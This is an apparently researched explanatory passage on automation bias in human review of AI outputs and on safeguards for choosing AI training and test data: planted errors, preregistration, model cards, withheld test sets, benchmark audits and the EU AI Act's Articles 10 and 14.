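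The estimate can be far too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of altered digits but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the task's definitions. Suppose an organisation plants altered digits, but its AI makes 100 errors in applying definitions. Reviewers will catch about 31 of these, and the formula will estimate a total of about 38, so the organisation will believe that about 7 errors remain when the true number is about 69. Planting mistakes that the AI made in the past is more realistic, but somebody noticed those mistakes, so they may still be easier to spot than the ones that went unnoticed.

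Airports have used this method to test baggage screeners for more than two decades. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, the software reveals that the threat was artificial, and if the screener misses it, the software reports and records the miss. This feedback also trains the screeners. The inserted images keep them used to finding threats, which matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

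Reviewers of a reliable AI face the same problem, since they may approve hundreds of outputs between real errors. But planted errors take time to review, and too many could make people suspicious of good advice. Screeners who learn to recognise the stored pictures will also score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

### Workload and accountability

None of these measures will work if reviewers don't have time to use them. If a proper check takes five minutes, a person who has to review 400 AI outputs in an eight-hour day can properly check only 96 and has to approve the rest at a glance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that people may default to accepting a model's output when their work demands more attention than they have. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists gave an AI program's estimates slightly more weight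 under time pressure.

The reviewer's experience also matters. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 when it gave these false alarms. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times.

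Thirty readings are too few to show that experts are immune to wrong AI suggestions. In the larger mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists more often than not. Moderately experienced radiologists correctly rated only 24.8% of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions, little better than beginners.

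Even a reviewer who spots an error may let it pass if overriding the AI is risky. Suppose employees get five times as much blame for wrongly overriding the AI as for wrongly following it. To keep blame to a minimum, an employee should override the AI only when at least 83% sure it is wrong. An employee who is 70% sure will approve the output, and the organisation will record this as agreement. Treating both kinds of mistake equally would change that decision, but more training on how to spot errors wouldn't.

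Rewards can help people catch AI errors, but they can also lead to worse decisions. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more of a chatbot's errors when they received payment and immediate feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues found that payment alone improved accuracy by making people more willing to override the AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment with 180 people in which rewards that varied reduced over-reliance and improved results, while fixed rewards led people to pursue the reward rather than good decisions. A bonus for every override, for example, would encourage people to reject good advice too.

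### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many systems used in hiring, credit and medicine. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically, which the Act calls automation bias. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

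These duties don't apply yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Awareness seems to be a weak safeguard. Most of Vicente and Matute's participants noticed that the AI made mistakes but still followed many of them. Vicente and Matute also point out that current laws don't define adequate supervision or how to ensure it. A company could meet an awareness requirement by putting a sentence on the screen, but the experiments suggest that changing the order of information or hiding the AI's answer can affect decisions more.

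In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that such policies assume people can reliably spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggests that they often can't. The policies may do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem safe and by shifting blame from the people who built or bought it to the employee who approved its output. Green proposed requiring agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable and that people can oversee it as planned.

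In a case described by Agudo and colleagues, officials in Catalonia use a program called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners will reoffend, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Yet only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The 3.2% figure covers all ratings, so officials may mostly be accepting accurate low-risk ones. But if they also approve nearly all of the high-risk ratings, their oversight does little to correct the program's errors.

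Defenders of oversight rules can reply that the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, not just to have a person present. Agudo and colleagues respond to the evidence of failure by trying to improve the oversight procedure rather than abandoning it. Green's own proposal allows human oversight where tests show that it works, and planting errors for overseers to catch could be one such test.

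A reviewer who catches some of an AI's errors improves overall accuracy only if they fix more errors than they introduce. Suppose a reviewer corrects 30% of the AI's errors and wrongly changes 1% of its right answers. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer fixes 30 errors in every 1,000 outputs and adds 9. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer fixes 6 and adds about 10. Review could still be worthwhile in the second case if it catches the most dangerous errors, or if the people affected need someone who can hear an appeal and take responsibility for the decision.

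## Which safeguards improve the choice of training and evaluation data?

People who review an AI system's outputs can catch individual errors, but they can't tell from the outputs alone whether its developer tested it on the right data. Safeguards for that choice have to come earlier. Suppose a company is building a program that uses photographs of moles to identify which patients family doctors should refer to a skin specialist. The company can make mistakes when it picks the photographs, has them labeled, tests the program or reports the results.

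### Before choosing a dataset

The team should first write down who the program is for and what it has to do. Here, it has to recommend referrals for adults of every skin tone, using photographs that family doctors take with ordinary phones. The team can then list the available datasets and give a reason for accepting or rejecting each one:

| Candidate | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Free public collection from specialist clinics | Use for training only | Better cameras, more cancers and few dark-skinned patients |
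| One hospital's archive | Reject | No record of how doctors confirmed the diagnoses |
| New photographs from 20 family practices | Use for testing | Matches the intended patients, but costs the most |

Making the list can reduce availability bias and show when data were chosen for convenience. If a dataset was chosen only because it is free, a manager can decide whether to pay for a better one.

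Next, the team should state what result would count against the program. It might decide that the program fails unless the evidence shows that it detects at least 85% of cancers in every skin-tone group. This guards against confirmation bias in the choice of test.

It can also show that a dataset is too small. If the test photographs include 20 cancers in dark-skinned patients and the program finds 18, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. If it finds 180 of 200, the range is 85% to 93%. The team would need far more than 20 cases to meet its own standard.

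In NIST's guidance on bias, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) advise developers to ask whether suitable data exist for the intended use and to involve people who know the setting. They also warn that making people aware of bias doesn't ensure that they can control it, so several of their remedies give other people the power to object.

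One safeguard is "effective challenge", which banks use to manage the risks of financial models. Experts question important design decisions and have enough authority to change them. Another is "three lines of defence", in which separate teams build the system, manage its risks and audit it. Schwartz and colleagues also advise against leaving an assessment of a system's likely harms entirely to the team that built it, because of confirmation bias and conflicts of interest. They call these measures promising but say none is a complete solution. The case for them rests more on reasoning and experience in banking than on experiments with AI teams.

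### Datasheets and model cards

A team can compare datasets only if it knows what they contain. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed that a dataset's creators answer standard questions about it, such as why they made it, how they collected the data and which tasks it should not be used for. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which describe a model's performance, intended use and limitations.

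Microsoft, Google and IBM soon began to try datasheets in their product teams. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and datasets, formally adopted model cards. It labels each model's general description file "Model Card", according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that, by late 2025, other papers had cited the datasheet and model card proposals more than 2,000 times each.

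Many developers still left the cards blank. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that in July 2022, only 40% of 55,280 models and 28% of 6,758 datasets on Hugging Face had a card with any text in it. In a sample of 378 model cards, few covered caveats and recommendations, which a team most needs to reject an unsuitable model.

There is some evidence that model cards affect which models people choose. For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Average weekly downloads of these models then rose by 29% (plausible range 11% to 48%), while downloads of a comparison group did not change significantly. The rise in downloads doesn't show that people chose better, because the experiment didn't measure whether the new users had picked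 a suitable model. A useful card should also put off people whose needs the model doesn't meet.

Documentation can also be wrong. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of records from a German bank that researchers widely use to test programs that predict credit risk. The records' documentation mixed up the codes for eight of the variables, so anyone who relied on it would, for example, have read the code for "rents a home" as "owns a home". The data dated from 1994, and a researcher published a corrected version in 2019 after tracing the original papers.

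Longjohn and colleagues propose that websites that host datasets require documentation and check its quality before release. They also point out that datasheets written years later for well-known datasets revealed warning signs that could have led people to find problems sooner. This suggests that documentation can help careful readers, but it doesn't show how many developers would have chosen different data.

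### During labelling

Suppose the company pays people to label 10,000 photographs as suspicious or harmless, and an AI suggests a label for each. The company can measure the AI's influence by hiding its suggestions for 1,000 random photographs. If people's labels match the AI's on 75% of those photographs and on 90% of the others, the suggestions moved about 15 in every 100 labels towards the AI's answer.

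In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, hiding GPT-4's suggestions changed the labels people chose, and they agreed with the model far less often. A 2012 review by Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues found a comparable effect in medicine. It covered 21 clinical trials in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others didn't. Those who knew exaggerated the treatment's benefit by an average of 36%, measured as an odds ratio.

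Hiding suggestions shows how much they influence people, but not which labels are right. To find that out, the company needs experts to label a random sample without seeing the AI's suggestions or the earlier labels. The sample has to include photographs everyone agreed on, since raters can all make the same mistake. If experts find that 8% of 400 labels are wrong, the error rate for the whole set is probably between 5% and 11%.

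The choice of raters may matter too. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors but also rejected more of its correct suggestions. A company could recruit raters with different attitudes to AI and assign photographs to them at random, so that one group's habits don't dominate the labels. Beck and colleagues didn't test whether a mixed group produces better labels than a uniform one.

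Outsiders often can't check who labelled a dataset. Longjohn and colleagues cite a survey of more than 100 papers that introduced image datasets. Of these papers, 36.6% didn't describe the labellers, and only 7.8% reported facts such as their age or gender.

### Fixing the test in advance

A company can commit in writing to its test data, scoring rules and pass marks before it sees any results. This is called preregistration, and other sciences have used it for much longer. Its main purpose is to prevent p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that gives a significant result.

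In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large US trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, after researchers had begun to register that outcome in advance. In a 2021 study of psychology papers, Anne Scheel and colleagues found that results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of ordinary papers and 44% of "registered reports", which a journal accepts before the researchers have any results.

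Registration may not explain all of these large differences, because researchers were not randomly assigned to preregister in either comparison. The later medical trials tested different treatments from the earlier ones, and psychologists may choose registered reports for ideas that are less likely to work.

AI tests are often quick and cheap, so a company could run a public benchmark in an afternoon, see that its model does well, and then "preregister" that benchmark. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes a form on which researchers would disclose their trial runs, including how many versions of a prompt they tried. Trying fifteen prompts can be legitimate, but readers need to know whether the researchers kept the one that gave the result they expected.

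*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) takes a stricter approach. The researchers tried their method on 14 existing models and then, on 25 March 2026, registered their datasets, settings and rules for choosing future models. They then tested six models released later. They couldn't have seen these results before registering because the models did not exist yet. A company could similarly register its tests before it starts training a new model.

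Software can also prevent a team from quietly changing its plan. In the experiment described in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the program that ran the tests would not start if even one character of the registered plan had changed. One part of the experiment failed repeatedly, so before the fifth attempt the researchers committed to recording the result as missing if it failed again, and it did. A software check like this proves that the plan stayed the same, but it can't prove that nobody had seen earlier results when they wrote the plan.

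### Withholding the test data

A company that can see its test data may gradually adjust its program to fit them, even without meaning to. To prevent this, someone outside the team can choose some of the test data and keep them secret. Physicists do something similar in blind analysis, hiding the final result from themselves until they have settled how to calculate it.

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) sets out a procedure of this kind for testing AI systems that do research. The team registers its plan, baseline and selection rule, and commits to a final version of its work before the evaluator reveals any final scores. To pass, the work has to meet this condition:

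lower confidence bound of (new score − baseline score) ≥ smallest useful gain

Suppose the company requires a new version of its program to be at least 2 points better than the old one. The new version scores 5 points higher, but the lower confidence bound on that gain is 1 point. It fails because the true gain could be less than 2 points.

The procedure also limits repeated attempts. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a useless program, a team that takes ten independent tests with such a program has a 40% chance of passing at least one. The evaluator therefore sets a total "error budget" in advance, and every test the team starts uses up part of it, even if the team abandons the test. If the chance of error were 0.5% per test, the chance of passing a useless program at least once in ten tests would be about 5%.

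Withholding data prevents a team from fitting its program to the test, but doesn't make the test relevant. If the outside evaluator used secret photographs from specialist clinics, the company would get a reliable measure of how its program performs on those clinics' patients rather than the intended ones. An evaluator could address both problems by choosing the data independently, based on the written description of the intended patients. The proposals for preregistration and secret tests in AI show that teams can follow such procedures, but don't measure whether teams then choose better data.

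### Reporting every result

The company should publish the results of every test it ran. A shared format makes this easier. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public database that records who ran each test and with what settings. It keeps conflicting results side by side. For example, Meta's LLaMA 65B model scored 63.7 on a general-knowledge benchmark with one piece of testing software and 48.8 with another.

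The database contains only results that people submit or find in public, so it can't show which tests a company ran but never mentioned. Registering tests in advance can help, because if a company registers 20 tests and publishes four results, everyone can see that 16 are missing.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) used an earlier version of this database for *Evaluation Cards*, which combines test results with information about the benchmarks and models. They examined about 102,000 results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and score lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. They also found that 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases.

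The median benchmark had 10.7% of the recommended documentation, equivalent to 3 of 28 fields. Reuel and colleagues' system found detailed records for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median partly reflects how much information the software could collect, not just how much the creators documented. The field for a link to a preregistered plan was empty for every benchmark, but the system leaves separate registries to record most decisions made before a test.

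Evaluation Cards show gaps but, by design, give no grades and set no pass mark. People interviewed for the project liked having the information in one place, but there is no evidence yet that developers choose different tests because of the cards.

### The STREAM reporting standard

STREAM is a 2025 checklist for developers reporting on whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

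Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No report met the other seven. For instance, none gave an example question from a benchmark or fully described how the testers had tried to get the best performance from the model. None clearly stated what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion about the model's risks, although Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks.

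OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for a single correct option. When the test's makers required models to pick every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had hidden an improvement in a potentially dangerous ability. OpenAI had no obvious reason to doubt its version, because the test's makers published their recommended method only after OpenAI's report.

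All three reports came out before STREAM, so these results provide a baseline for later comparisons but can't show whether the standard changes what developers do. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that reports were already becoming more detailed, so an improvement after 2025 wouldn't by itself show that STREAM had caused it.

### Auditing benchmarks and companies

Software can now look for faulty questions before a team adopts a benchmark. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The tool reported major problems in 25.7% of the tasks, including unclear instructions, wrong official answers and tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate ranged from 13% in mathematics to 42% in safety.

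When people reviewed 56 of the major problems, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If the 73% rate held throughout, about 19% of the tasks would have a confirmed major problem, not counting any problems the software missed. In one set of tasks, it missed 7 of 21 faults that the benchmark's maintainers had independently decided to fix.

Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on two popular benchmarks by almost 10% and changed the ranking of models. Higher scores alone don't prove that the tasks were faulty, because removing any set of hard tasks would also raise the average. The tool checks whether each task is fair on its own terms, not whether the benchmark resembles the work of a company's customers.

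There is better evidence that finding faults can change choices. OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in its internal evaluations after finding that the grading was unreliable. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 proposed fixes to 22 tasks. Both acted without seeing the automated audit, so these cases support auditing in general more than this tool.

An outside auditor can examine a whole company as well as its benchmarks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors get secure access to confidential information and choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out serious deception. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible.

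Brundage and colleagues cite tests by UK and US government institutes that found safety problems, which developers fixed before release. This is evidence that outside testing can improve a model, but not that developers later chose better tests themselves. Several of the people who wrote the proposal also work for organisations that assess AI models, so they could benefit from more demand for audits.

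### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act will make some of these safeguards a legal duty for high-risk systems, although it won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Developers will have to manage and examine how they collect, label and clean their data, and what they assume the data measure. They must assess whether they have enough suitable data, identify gaps, and look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system.

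The company with the mole program would therefore have to consider whether photographs from specialist clinics represent patients in family practices. To find out whether its program misses more cancers in some ethnic groups, it might also need to know patients' ethnicity, which EU law treats as sensitive data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced the previous rule on using such data, in Article 10 of the AI Act, with a new Article 4a. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* shows that developers of high-risk systems may exceptionally use the data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the change as extending the legal basis for this work.

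Article 9 also requires developers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds they defined beforehand. However, the Act doesn't generally require them to publish those thresholds or let an outsider hold the test data. Its definition of testing data, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), refers to "an independent evaluation" without specifying who must carry it out. Developers assess their own compliance for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk. A team with confirmation bias could therefore choose a weak threshold, pass its own test and sincerely believe it had complied.

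### Cost, secrecy and paperwork

Small companies may be unable to afford three separate teams or an extensive audit, and even a datasheet takes time. But some of the safeguards with the best evidence are cheap. A company that already pays for labelling can hide the AI's suggestions from labellers on a tenth of the items at little extra cost. New test data cost much more, so it makes sense to spend the most on them where a mistake would cause serious harm.

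There are stronger reasons to keep some tests secret. A published question about a dangerous virus could help an attacker, and a published test can end up in a model's training data. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers remove the sensitive details from one example question and let a trusted outsider examine the full test. Brundage and colleagues propose that some auditors inspect confidential material on a company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The public would then have to trust the auditor, so it matters who pays for the audit and whether the company can replace an auditor who gives an unfavorable report.

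Most models on Hugging Face had an empty model card four years after the first proposals, which supports the worry about paperwork. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could likewise become box-ticking. Reuel and colleagues try to reduce the work by collecting information automatically, but software can't recover unrecorded reasons.

A requirement is harder to ignore if work can't continue without it, as with the program that wouldn't start after a change of plan. Even then, a team can write a vague reason for its favourite dataset and carry on. To test whether a requirement improves the choice, a website that hosts datasets could ask a random half of its users to describe their intended use and compare three datasets before downloading one. Experts who don't know which half a user was in could then judge how well each chosen dataset suits the user's purpose.
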